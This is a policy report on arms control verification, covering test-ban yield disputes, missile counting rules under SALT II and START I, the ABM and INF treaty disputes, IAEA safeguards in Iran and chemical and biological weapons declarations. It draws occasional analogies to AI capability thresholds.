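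American agencies disagreed about whether a violation was probable. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, describes the split in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought a violation was probable, while the State and Energy departments and the CIA did not. The dispute was over the size of the offset, and Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the process, because the charge relieved pressure to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. He was judging a decision that went against his own department, but the even split shows that the seismic data could settle little by itself.

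### The Joint Verification Experiment

One way to settle the offset was to measure the yield of a Soviet explosion at the test site and compare it with the seismic signal. In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed that each side do this at the other's test site. The Office of Technology Assessment noted the argument that the Soviet government would have been unlikely to make this offer if it had cheated in Kazakhstan, because a better correction could also be used to re-estimate the yields of its past tests.

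The United States and the Soviet Union carried out the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. A Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method, CORRTEX, uses a satellite hole parallel to the one holding the bomb. For a yield near 150 kilotons, the holes are typically about ten metres apart. The team lowers an electrical cable down the satellite hole to a point below the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the short circuit moves upwards. The team then calculates the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

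Ifft reports that both sides were satisfied with the results. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge that the Soviet Union had likely violated the limit. Hafemeister attributes the withdrawal to the CORRTEX measurements and a proper allowance for the geology, but adds that the existing seismic evidence should have been enough. Ifft writes that it is still unknown whether any Soviet test exceeded the limit, and unclear how often American tests did so by accident.

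On-site measurement was also inexact. CORRTEX has an uncertainty factor of about 1.3 for yields above 50 kilotons, so if it reads 150 kilotons, the true yield is probably between 115 and 195. The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismic methods to do equally well once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site. The experiment could therefore help resolve the argument over geology, but it could not help inspectors tell 160 kilotons from 150.

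### Duties that depend on the plan

The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990 with a new protocol. The limit still applied to the yield a test actually produced, but the other side's main verification rights now depended on the yield the tester planned. Ifft and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describe the main rules:

- The testing state must give advance notice of every test.
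- For tests above 35 kilotons, the other side may carry out an on-site inspection.
- For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side may measure the yield with a cable in a satellite hole. Seismic monitoring also applies, and each country made three seismic stations available for it.

The planned yield is the only workable trigger for a cable measurement, because the other side must install the cable before the explosion. The testing state must therefore give notice and state its planned yield early enough for the other side to bring its equipment. The right to measure applies even if the bomb then yields only 5 kilotons, so the two states do not have to wait for the result, or agree on it, to know that the testing state must admit the other side.

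The gap between 50 and 150 kilotons also allows for unintentional errors in predicting yield. A test planned just below 50 kilotons, and so conducted without a cable, would have to produce three times its intended yield to break the limit. Even the Bravo test, whose designers badly underestimated its yield, did not exceed its prediction by that much.

The gap gives less protection against a false plan. A state could declare 45 kilotons, avoid measurement by the cable and set off 200. Distant seismometers would still record the explosion, and at a calibrated site an estimate of 200 kilotons would imply a true yield of roughly 154 to 260, entirely above the limit. A smaller violation would be harder to prove, because an estimate of 170 would imply a yield of 131 to 221, a range that includes yields below the limit.

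The two countries barely used these arrangements. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. A Soviet moratorium in 1991 kept American teams from monitoring any tests under the protocol. The protocol let the parties act before they knew a test's yield, but they still had to judge how much doubt to accept when a measured yield was close to 150 kilotons. The same problem arises when an AI evaluation gives a result near a capability threshold.

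## Judging missiles by their flight tests

A satellite photograph of a missile silo reveals little about what the missile can do, because it doesn't show the missile's warheads, range or lifting power. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit some of these abilities, and they mostly agreed beforehand on what a flight test would prove. They chose this over requiring each other to announce when a missile had gained a limited ability, because each could follow the other's tests with its own sensors.

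### Once tested, always counted

By the 1970s a single missile could send several warheads, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), to different targets. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have allowed each side 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, at most 820 of them for land-based intercontinental missiles. These limits were hard to apply because the same missile could carry one warhead or several.

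The negotiators solved this by counting missiles according to their test record. Under the Federation of American Scientists' text of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), a missile type counts as having MIRVs once its owner has flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if other tests used only one. Similarly, once a launcher has held or fired a missile with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counts towards the limit, except those used only for testing or training.

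The rule deliberately overcounts. A state that tests a missile once with MIRVs and then deploys it with single warheads still uses part of its quota. States can also test a missile with more warheads than it carries when deployed. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads but never deployed it with more than three.

To release MIRVs, a missile turns towards one aim point, lets a warhead go and then turns towards the next. A state might have tried to avoid the rules by practising these turns without releasing anything, so SALT II limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released or dispensed".

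The treaty set a range threshold of 600 kilometres for air-launched cruise missiles. It defined range as the distance a missile could cover in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. If one missile flew more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of that type counted as over the threshold, but a shorter flight did not prove that the type was below it.

SALT II also let each side test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant, or if its length, diameter or weight differed by more than 5% from existing types. The owner had to notify the other side of the first launch and of the twenty-fifth, or of the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. After that, the owner could not change the missile's size or weight by more than 5%. Counting launches meant the negotiators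 did not have to decide when the missile was good enough to be considered a finished weapon.

### Warheads and throw-weight under START I

START I, signed in July 1991, counted each missile type as carrying a set number of warheads. For a new type, according to the US Department of State's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, this was the largest number it had carried in a flight test, with each simulated release counted as a warhead. A missile that released three warheads and made seven more release manoeuvres without dropping anything therefore counted as carrying ten.

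A state could still have tested a large missile with only a few warheads and added more later. START I limited this by calculating a minimum from the missile's throw-weight, which is roughly the weight of its warheads, the device that releases them, and its decoys. For new types that carried a single warhead or reused an existing front section built for several, the rule was:

minimum warheads = 0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down

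A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 150 kilograms would score 5.3, so it would count as carrying at least five warheads even if it had never flown with more than three.

This made it important to measure throw-weight correctly, and START I also capped each side's total at 3,600 metric tons. The basic rule in the US Department of State's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* set a missile type's throw-weight at the greatest it had shown in flight. For new types, the figure could not be lower than the weight the missile could theoretically carry 11,000 kilometres, or 9,500 kilometres if launched from a submarine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* says this minimum was meant to stop a state from registering a figure well below a missile's potential.

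The state developing the missile did the calculation by its own methods. It had to assume full fuel tanks and almost no leftover propellant, which made it harder to deliberately understate the result.

Early tests needed special treatment because the design could still change and because Soviet engineers put extra instruments on early missiles. The protocol ignored the first seven flights unless one of them exceeded the highest figure from later flights by more than 20% or 250 kilograms, whichever was less. If the highest later figure was 1,000 kilograms, an early flight with 1,150 would not count, but one with 1,250 would.

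The negotiators also closed a loophole involving dead weight. A missile could carry a heavy block and drop it just before its engine shut down, so that the block would not count as payload. Engineers would still learn how the missile performed with a heavier load, and the state could later replace the block with warheads. START I therefore counted anything dropped from the final stage after the missile came within 1,000 metres per second of its final speed.

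Definitions could still fail to fit the missiles they were written for. The negotiators wrote one throw-weight rule for a design that the Americans believed only the Soviet SS-N-23 had. Late in the talks, the Soviets said they had no missile of that design. The United States let them calculate the SS-N-23's throw-weight under the ordinary rule but reserved the right to challenge later missiles of similar design.

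START I did make owners say what a new missile could do, in more detail than any launch notice. The US Department of State's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* tied these statements to events that were easy to date:

- At least 48 hours before the first prototype left the factory, the owner had to give its launch weight and the throw-weight it could carry over a set distance.
- At least seven days before the eighth flight test, the owner had to state how much the missile could carry over five distances. For land-based missiles, these ran from 8,000 to 12,000 kilometres.
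- No later than five days after the twentieth flight test, the owner had to declare the missile a new type. The declaration came sooner if the owner chose, or if it planned to deploy the missile earlier.

One notice did depend on a result. If a flight showed a greater throw-weight than the registered figure, the owner had to report the new figure within five days. This comes close to an achievement trigger, but the duty could arise only from a particular flight, which the other side had a good chance of observing. The parties had also agreed on how to measure throw-weight. If they disagreed about a figure, the owner's figure applied until their joint commission settled the dispute.

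### Sharing the missile's own measurements

A missile's telemetry includes readings such as engine thrust and fuel use. SALT II let each side encrypt telemetry except where doing so impeded verification. The testing state was the first to judge whether its encryption impeded verification, and only it knew what the encrypted data contained.

START I replaced this standard with a stricter rule. The testing state had to broadcast all the measurements it made on board and could not encrypt or jam them. After the flight, it had to hand over tapes of the broadcast. The other side needed a key to the format to read the tapes, and the testing state had 65 days to supply that key, according to a Federation of American Scientists text of the telemetry rules.

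This exchange is arms control's closest precedent for sharing AI evaluation results, because the recipient got the raw data and could draw its own conclusions. But the testing state chose what to measure and could withhold data from up to 11 flights a year. According to the US Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, the receiving side could not publish the data without agreement, so outside experts could not check its conclusions.

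New START, in force from 2011, required the parties to share much less telemetry. Its protocol, published by the US Department of Defense, let the testing side choose which launches to share data from. A critic in The Daily Signal objected that the two governments had agreed to exchange data on only one test a year, and expected Russia to hand over telemetry from ageing missiles rather than new ones. However, New START did not limit throw-weight, and its inspectors could count the warheads actually on a missile, so the parties needed little telemetry to check its limits. The criticism is stronger if the aim was to learn what Russia's new missiles could do.

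### Where the ABM Treaty's ban began

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. According to the US Department of State's summary, it banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. But the treaty did not define "development", which could have covered anything from a first sketch to a finished weapon.

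Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate during its 1972 hearings that the ban began when a prototype or early working model moved from the laboratory to field testing. One reason was that satellites and other national technical means could not monitor work inside a laboratory. The boundary therefore depended on what the other side could see, and a laboratory breakthrough could fall outside the ban even if it mattered far more than a field test.

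The definition became important after President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme that included research on lasers and other space-based defences. In 1985 the administration announced that a broader reading of the treaty was legally correct, though it continued to follow the restrictive one. Under the broad reading, the United States could develop and test space-based defences that used new technologies, but it could not deploy them.

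The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* argued for the broad reading. It said that the treaty defined ABM systems as the interceptor missiles, launchers and radars of 1972, and that an agreed statement dealt separately with systems based on future technologies. It reasoned that if the negotiators had expected such systems and provided for talks on limiting them, they must have allowed states to develop them. It also claimed that the negotiators' testimony to Congress supported this view.

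Supporters of the broad reading also had a practical argument. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* warned that the restrictive reading would reduce SDI to an "endless, wasteful research program".

Defenders of the restrictive reading, including Smith, replied that the treaty defined an ABM system by its purpose of countering strategic missiles. The treaty described such systems as "currently consisting of" the three components, which suggests that the list was not exhaustive. They took the agreed statement to concern new technologies in fixed, land-based systems, because the treaty banned mobile and space-based systems without mentioning technology. This reading fits the text better, since the broad one makes the word "currently" almost redundant. The Clinton administration returned to the restrictive reading in 1993.

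The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which favoured the broad reading, acknowledged that even the restrictive reading allowed research on every kind of technology and field tests of new components at fixed sites on land. The two sides disagreed about which field tests the treaty banned, but neither claimed that it restricted laboratory work.

### The 9M729 and evidence split between tests

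The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A state could still test a missile of that range from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to put the missile on ships or aircraft.

The United States accused Russia of using this exception to develop a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes two sets of flights. Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each set could look lawful alone, but together they would show that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range.

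The treaty's rules applied to missile types rather than individual flights, which connected the two sets of tests. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) explains that the long flights had already shown the missile's range, so Russia broke the treaty as soon as it put the missile on a mobile launcher, regardless of the short flights. The American finding quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2018) went further and treated every missile of the type as prohibited, along with every launcher of the type used or tested to launch one.

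Russia denied the charge and, according to SIPRI, made counter-accusations against the United States. The United States first raised the matter in 2013, but a formal meeting in November 2016 made little progress. Coats said Russia acknowledged the missile only after Washington published its designation in late 2017. Russia then said the missile could not reach the banned ranges. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister and launcher and gave a maximum range of 480 kilometres, but a static display cannot show how far a missile can fly.

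The dispute was over whether the missile that flew far from the fixed launcher was the same type as the one on the mobile launcher. American officials said it was, but outsiders could not check because the evidence came from intelligence that Washington did not publish in full. Washington had reason to be careful. Coats said Russia kept asking for details to work out how the United States had detected the tests. He also said Russia refused to explain the long flights, although it could have answered the charge by identifying a different missile that had made them. That refusal counts against Russia's denial, but it is weaker evidence than public flight data would have been. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

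A type rule can connect evidence from separate tests only if someone can show that the tests involved the same type of missile. A similar problem could arise in AI if a threshold required two abilities together and a developer tested each on a different version of its model.

### New kinds of weapon and the end of New START

Counting rules work best for familiar weapons and may not cover one that is neither an ordinary ballistic missile nor a heavy bomber. START I therefore required the owner to report any new kind of strategic weapon within 30 days of its first flight test, unless the parties had already raised it in their joint commission. The report had to describe the weapon and give the date of the test.

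Under New START, a party that believed a new kind of strategic weapon was "emerging" could raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body. It did not have to wait for a flight test, so it could act earlier than under START I. But it first had to find out about the other side's weapon, and the treaty did not require the weapon to count towards the limits once the commission had discussed it.

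Avangard, a Russian glider that a ballistic missile carries to very high speed, was fairly easy to cover under New START because Russia mounted it on an existing type of intercontinental missile that the treaty already limited. The parties did not have to agree on whether the glider itself was a new kind of weapon. Russia showed the system to American inspectors in November 2019, shortly before putting it into service.

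Other Russian projects, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, had no such connection to a treaty-limited missile. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) reports that in May 2019 American officials told senators Russia was developing new kinds of strategic weapons that would not count under the treaty. Russian officials also said the treaty did not cover the torpedo or the cruise missile.

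New START's expiry in February 2026 ended the right to raise such weapons in the commission, although the commission had not met since 2021 and Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023. It also ended the ban on hiding weapons from the other side's satellites and the duty to declare a new missile type. Under the notice form published by the US Department of Defense, a declaration had to include technical data and details of an exhibition where the other side could see the missile. Each government can still follow the other's flight tests with its own sensors, but neither has to tell the other which missile type it is testing or let inspectors examine it afterwards.

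## Declaring nuclear, chemical and biological production and research

Other states can observe a missile flight, but they can't see inside a building used to enrich uranium, make nerve agent or grow anthrax bacteria. Civilian industry and medicine also use many of the same materials and machines. The main agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons therefore call for states to declare sites, quantities and purposes. Other states must then judge for themselves whether the declared work could supply a weapon, and how quickly.

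### When a state must declare a nuclear facility

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on its nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure, seal and film the material to check that the state has not diverted any to weapons. They need design information on each facility, such as its layout and capacity, to plan this work.

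Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows a standard pattern, requires this information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. The exact deadline is in Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more detailed accompanying document. The 1976 version of the code, as quoted by Carnegie Endowment (2009), normally let a state wait until 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material. By then the state could have built most of the plant, and the IAEA had too little time to prepare.

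The IAEA's Board of Governors changed the code in 1992. The model text in the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement* (2017) sets a series of deadlines:

| What the state must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design information | As soon as it decides to build or authorises construction, whichever is earlier |
| Further design information | As the design develops |
| Questionnaire based on construction plans | 180 days before construction starts |
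| Questionnaire on the plant as built | 180 days before nuclear material first arrives |
| Planned significant changes to the plant | As soon as it decides to make them |

Both versions of Code 3.1 have an activity trigger, but the modified code moves it back from the arrival of uranium to the decision to build. This gives the IAEA years of extra warning. However, outsiders can no longer check the trigger date, because satellite photographs of a building site don't show when officials decided to build there.

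### The dispute over Fordow

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges connected in groups called cascades. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90%.

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment site, a pilot plant for enrichment up to 5%. The plant, called Fordow, is about 20 kilometres north of Qom. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), inspectors who visited that October found it at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades. No centrifuges had been installed yet, and the building matched the design information Iran had supplied.

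Iran and the IAEA disagreed about whether Iran's notice about Fordow was late. Iran had accepted the modified code in February 2003, then announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the original one. It said it had decided on Fordow in the second half of 2007 and planned to start operating it in 2011, so its notice would have been early under the original code. The IAEA replied that a state cannot drop the modified code on its own, so even by Iran's dates the notice was about two years overdue.

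The date of the decision also mattered because, if Iran had decided to build the plant before March 2007, it would have had to give notice under a rule it still accepted at the time. Some IAEA member states alleged that design work had started in 2006, and satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. To check Iran's account, the IAEA asked to see the original drawings and interview the designers.

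The IAEA had the better legal argument, since Iran had accepted the modified code by an exchange of letters and the IAEA had not agreed to release Iran from it. It is less clear how serious the breach was. Six months before the Fordow notice, the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) considered Iran's failure to apply the code at two other sites. The adviser found this failure inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements but thought it "difficult to conclude" that Iran had breached the safeguards agreement itself, because the IAEA had accepted the original deadline for about 22 years.

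Iran had by then declared the site, its capacity and a purpose. It said Fordow was a fallback that would keep enrichment going if someone bombed its main plant at Natanz. President Obama said the plant's size and configuration were inconsistent with a peaceful programme. Inspectors could confirm the number of places for centrifuges, but that number was consistent with both Iran's explanation and Obama's. Iran planned to enrich uranium to no more than 5% at Fordow, but the plant was physically able to go higher, and Iran later used it to enrich to 20% and then to 60%.

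### Research without nuclear material

A state could work on enrichment for years before it brought uranium into a laboratory, and ordinary safeguards would not oblige it to report that work. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state can conclude with the IAEA, partly closes this gap. The *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to give the location and a general description of research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material. The fuel cycle here includes enriching uranium, making reactor fuel, running reactors and reprocessing used fuel to separate plutonium.

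The duty is strictest for research that the government funds, authorises or controls. For private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only on enrichment, reprocessing and some work on waste. The state must also declare its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years and the places that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge rotor tubes.

The protocol excludes theoretical and basic research. Its definition of the fuel cycle also omits warhead design, so the research clause does not require declaring computer models of a bomb or tests of its conventional explosives.

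The declaration need not include results. After its first declaration, a state updates the information by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. If a laboratory began testing a new kind of centrifuge in January 2026, the state would have to declare the laboratory's location by 15 May 2027, but not whether the centrifuge worked. The ten-year plan might reveal the project sooner, but only in general terms.

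The equipment lists have also aged. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), a study by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, found that in 25 years nobody had used the procedure for updating them. A new enrichment method could therefore need machines that are on neither list. The research clause should still cover such a method during development, because the clause refers to enrichment in general rather than to particular machines.

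### The move to 60% and the particles near 84%

Iran had enriched uranium to 5% and to 20% before it accepted a lower limit in a 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. It went back to 5% in July 2019 and to 20% in January 2021. On 13 April 2021 it sent the IAEA an updated design questionnaire for its pilot plant at Natanz. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran said it intended to enrich up to 60%, starting from 5% material, and described two ways of connecting the cascades to do it. Production started four days later.

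This notice comes close to declaring a capability, because uranium enriched to 60% has already lost nearly all its atoms other than uranium-235. Natural uranium has about 138 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 60% there are two for every three, and at 90% there is one for every nine. The duty was still triggered by an activity, though. Iran owed the notice because it was changing how it ran the plant, and would have owed it even if the cascades had never enriched uranium past 30%.

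In November 2022 Iran declared that it would also enrich uranium to 60% at Fordow, using two connected cascades. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), inspectors arrived unannounced on 21 January 2023 and found the two cascades connected in a way substantially different from what Iran had declared. Iran said it had made the change on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day.

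Samples that inspectors took on 22 January contained particles enriched to 83.7%. Al-Monitor (2023) reported that Iran attributed them to "unintended fluctuations" in the enrichment process. That is plausible, because the purity of the gas can briefly overshoot when operators reconnect or restart a cascade. The IAEA found only particles, which suggests, according to an Associated Press story carried in WISH-TV's *UN report*, that Iran was not building up a stockpile above 60%. But a deliberate trial run could leave similar traces, so the particles alone cannot show what Iran intended.

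On 23 January, the day after taking the samples, the IAEA wrote to Iran that failing to declare the plant's new pipework in advance was inconsistent with Iran's safeguards agreement. The 83.7% figure, which caused alarm abroad, came from the IAEA's own sampling.

The IAEA cited the episode as proof that it could detect changes in good time. Detection within five days was quick, but it depended on inspectors who could arrive without warning and take samples. With only the declaration, other states would have believed that the cascades were still connected in the old way.

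### Iran's safeguards since June 2025

Iran stopped applying the modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) calls Iran the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that is not applying the modified code. As a result, the IAEA has received no early design information on several reactors that Iran has publicly said it plans to build.

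On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows how little the declaration conveyed, since seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in a tunnel network that the attackers had hit.

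Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on steps to resume inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran ended the agreement on 20 November. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 halted inspections again, and since then inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September.

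The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the June 2025 attacks began. The agency had verified all but 8 kilograms of it, but can no longer say how much remains or where it is, although its guidelines call for checking such material every month. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, but that this did not mean Iran had one. A bomb would also require further enrichment, a metal core and a working design, and inspectors cannot tell from the amount of uranium whether Iran has achieved any of these.

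In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. The IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

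Iran's security argument has some merit, because a plant's location is useful to attackers as well as inspectors. But keeping the uranium's location secret from attackers also keeps it from the IAEA, so other governments cannot tell whether Iran is protecting the material or diverting it.

### Chemical thresholds and next year's production

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than nuclear safeguards in requiring states to declare civilian industry. It bans chemical weapons completely, but many of the chemicals used to make them also have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts these chemicals into three schedules, with higher reporting thresholds for those that industry uses more. States send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

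| Chemicals | Examples | A state must declare the site above | Must it also declare next year's plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, sulphur mustard | 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical work; any amount for work on protection | Yes |
| Schedule 2, Part A | BZ, amiton | 1 kilogram a year of BZ, 100 kilograms of the others | Yes |
| Schedule 2, Part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | Yes |
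| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes a year | Yes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | No |

A state may also never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to processing and consuming a chemical as well as producing it. The thresholds in the last two rows apply only to production.

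Suppose two factories make thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but is also a precursor of mustard gas. One plans to make 1.1 tonnes next year and the other 0.9 tonnes. The first factory's government must declare the plan at least 60 days before the year begins, and the actual output within 90 days after it ends. The declaration covers the site, its owner, its capacity, the amount and the purpose, such as sale to an ink maker. The second factory's government does not have to declare anything about its factory.

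If the second factory wins a new order in June and raises its plan to 1.2 tonnes, its government must declare the extra activity at least five days before it begins. If the first factory cuts back to 0.9 tonnes, it remains declarable for three more years, because the rule also covers plants that exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years. This makes it harder to avoid the duty by falling below the threshold for a year. However, the threshold applies to each plant separately, so a site with two plants making 0.9 tonnes each would stay below it. Russia could avoid admitting observers in much the same way, by dividing an exercise.

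A declaration doesn't automatically lead to an inspection. For thiodiglycol, routine inspections begin only above 10 tonnes a year, so the OPCW would normally have to take the first factory's figures on trust. Another government could demand a challenge inspection at either factory, but no government requested one anywhere in the convention's first 25 years.

The thresholds are a compromise with industry. Phosgene was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, yet a plant can make 29 tonnes a year without a declaration because plastics manufacturers use large quantities of it. Like AI laws that count training compute, the convention uses an amount as a proxy for danger. The declared capacity also covers only production of the industrial chemical. Turning it into a usable weapon takes further steps, which the owner of an ink factory may not know how to carry out.

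Schedules can also miss new weapons. Novichok nerve agents joined Schedule 1 only in June 2020, more than two years after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. Using them as weapons was already illegal, because the ban covers any toxic chemical intended for that purpose, but until then states had no duty to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals.

### Declaring the weapons themselves

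The convention also requires a holdings declaration, separate from the yearly industry reports. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare whether it has chemical weapons, where they are and how much of each agent it holds. It must also list any production facilities it has had since 1946, and laboratories and test sites that existed mainly to develop chemical weapons. Eight states declared stockpiles, totalling about 72,000 tonnes of agent. The United States destroyed the last of these stockpiles in July 2023.

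Syria shows the weakness of a one-time declaration. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW experts then found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. Inspectors could verify the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but they had no total against which to check for undeclared weapons.

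### The biological forms

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors and no thresholds. Bacteria multiply, so a state can grow a large amount from a small sample, and a limit like the one-tonne threshold for thiodiglycol would provide little warning. The convention instead bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same culture can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory but unlawful in a weapons programme.

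In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year through what they call confidence-building measures, and they expanded these in 1991. A return covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. Three of its forms bear most directly on weapons:

- Form A, part 1, covers laboratories with the highest level of containment, where staff handle the most dangerous pathogens.
- Form A, part 2, covers national biological defence research, including its aims, funding, sites, staff numbers and types of work.
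- Form F covers past offensive and defensive research programmes since 1946.

Other forms cover disease outbreaks, publication of research, national laws and vaccine production. The duty is a political commitment, and many governments ignore it. In the early 2020s about 100 of roughly 185 parties sent a return each year, up from about 70 a decade earlier. Some governments report little more than that they have nothing to declare, and governments can choose not to publish their returns.

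Even a complete and truthful declaration cannot show that a programme is harmless, because defensive research and weapons development involve much of the same work. A defence laboratory may need to grow a pathogen, study what makes it deadly and spray it in a sealed chamber to test masks and detectors. The state describes the programme's aims in Form A, part 2, but no inspector checks the description.

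The Soviet Union submitted declarations in the first round under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation that the government had set up in the 1970s, after signing the convention. Its institutes did some medical work, so the government could truthfully declare a laboratory and its civilian research while concealing its military purpose. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. For more than a decade, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

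In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. They concluded from the equipment and the scale of the work that the programme was offensive, but their hosts insisted that it was defensive. The visitors could also draw on the account of Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who had defected to Britain in 1989.

In its 1992 return, the first to include Form F, Russia admitted to an offensive programme that had run from 1946 until March 1992. It acknowledged research but denied that the Soviet Union had stockpiled biological weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, emigrated to the United States that year and described a programme able to produce tonnes of dried anthrax and prepared to load smallpox into missile warheads. Alibek had reason to dramatise his account, and outsiders have not been able to confirm all of it. They have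 never inspected Russia's main military biological laboratories, where they could have found the best evidence either way. The US State Department has since repeatedly called Russia's returns incomplete and misleading, and Russia denies having an offensive programme.

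## Duties triggered by an attained capability or result

Soviet officials could describe Biopreparat's laboratories truthfully because the biological declaration forms covered research but not its results. Very few agreements attach a duty or a right to a result. Those that come closest are a European rule on new weapons, the treaty definition of a nuclear-armed state, a condition in an American research grant and a clause in a contract between two AI companies.

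### Showing a new weapon after it enters service

The Vienna Document, which sets the notice rules for military exercises in Europe, also requires states to show one another new weapons. Under the OSCE's *Decision No. 11/10* (2010), the first state to deploy a new type of major weapon in the area the document covers must arrange a demonstration for all the other members as early as it can, and within a year of the start of deployment. If Poland fields a tank that Germany has already demonstrated, Poland does not have to show it again.

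Strictly speaking, this duty has an activity trigger, since deployment is an activity. But deployment is closer to an achievement than the launch that triggers a launch notice, because armies seldom field a weapon that doesn't work. Russia paraded its T-14 tank through Red Square in May 2015 and went on testing it for years, but neither the parade nor a successful trial obliged Russia to demonstrate the tank.

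The duty also depends on location, because the document covers Europe and Central Asia but not North America. The United States could use a new tank in Texas for years and owe a demonstration only once it sent the tank to Germany. Likewise, an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff makes each service's headquarters responsible for submitting photographs and technical information on new types that it deploys into the area the document covers.

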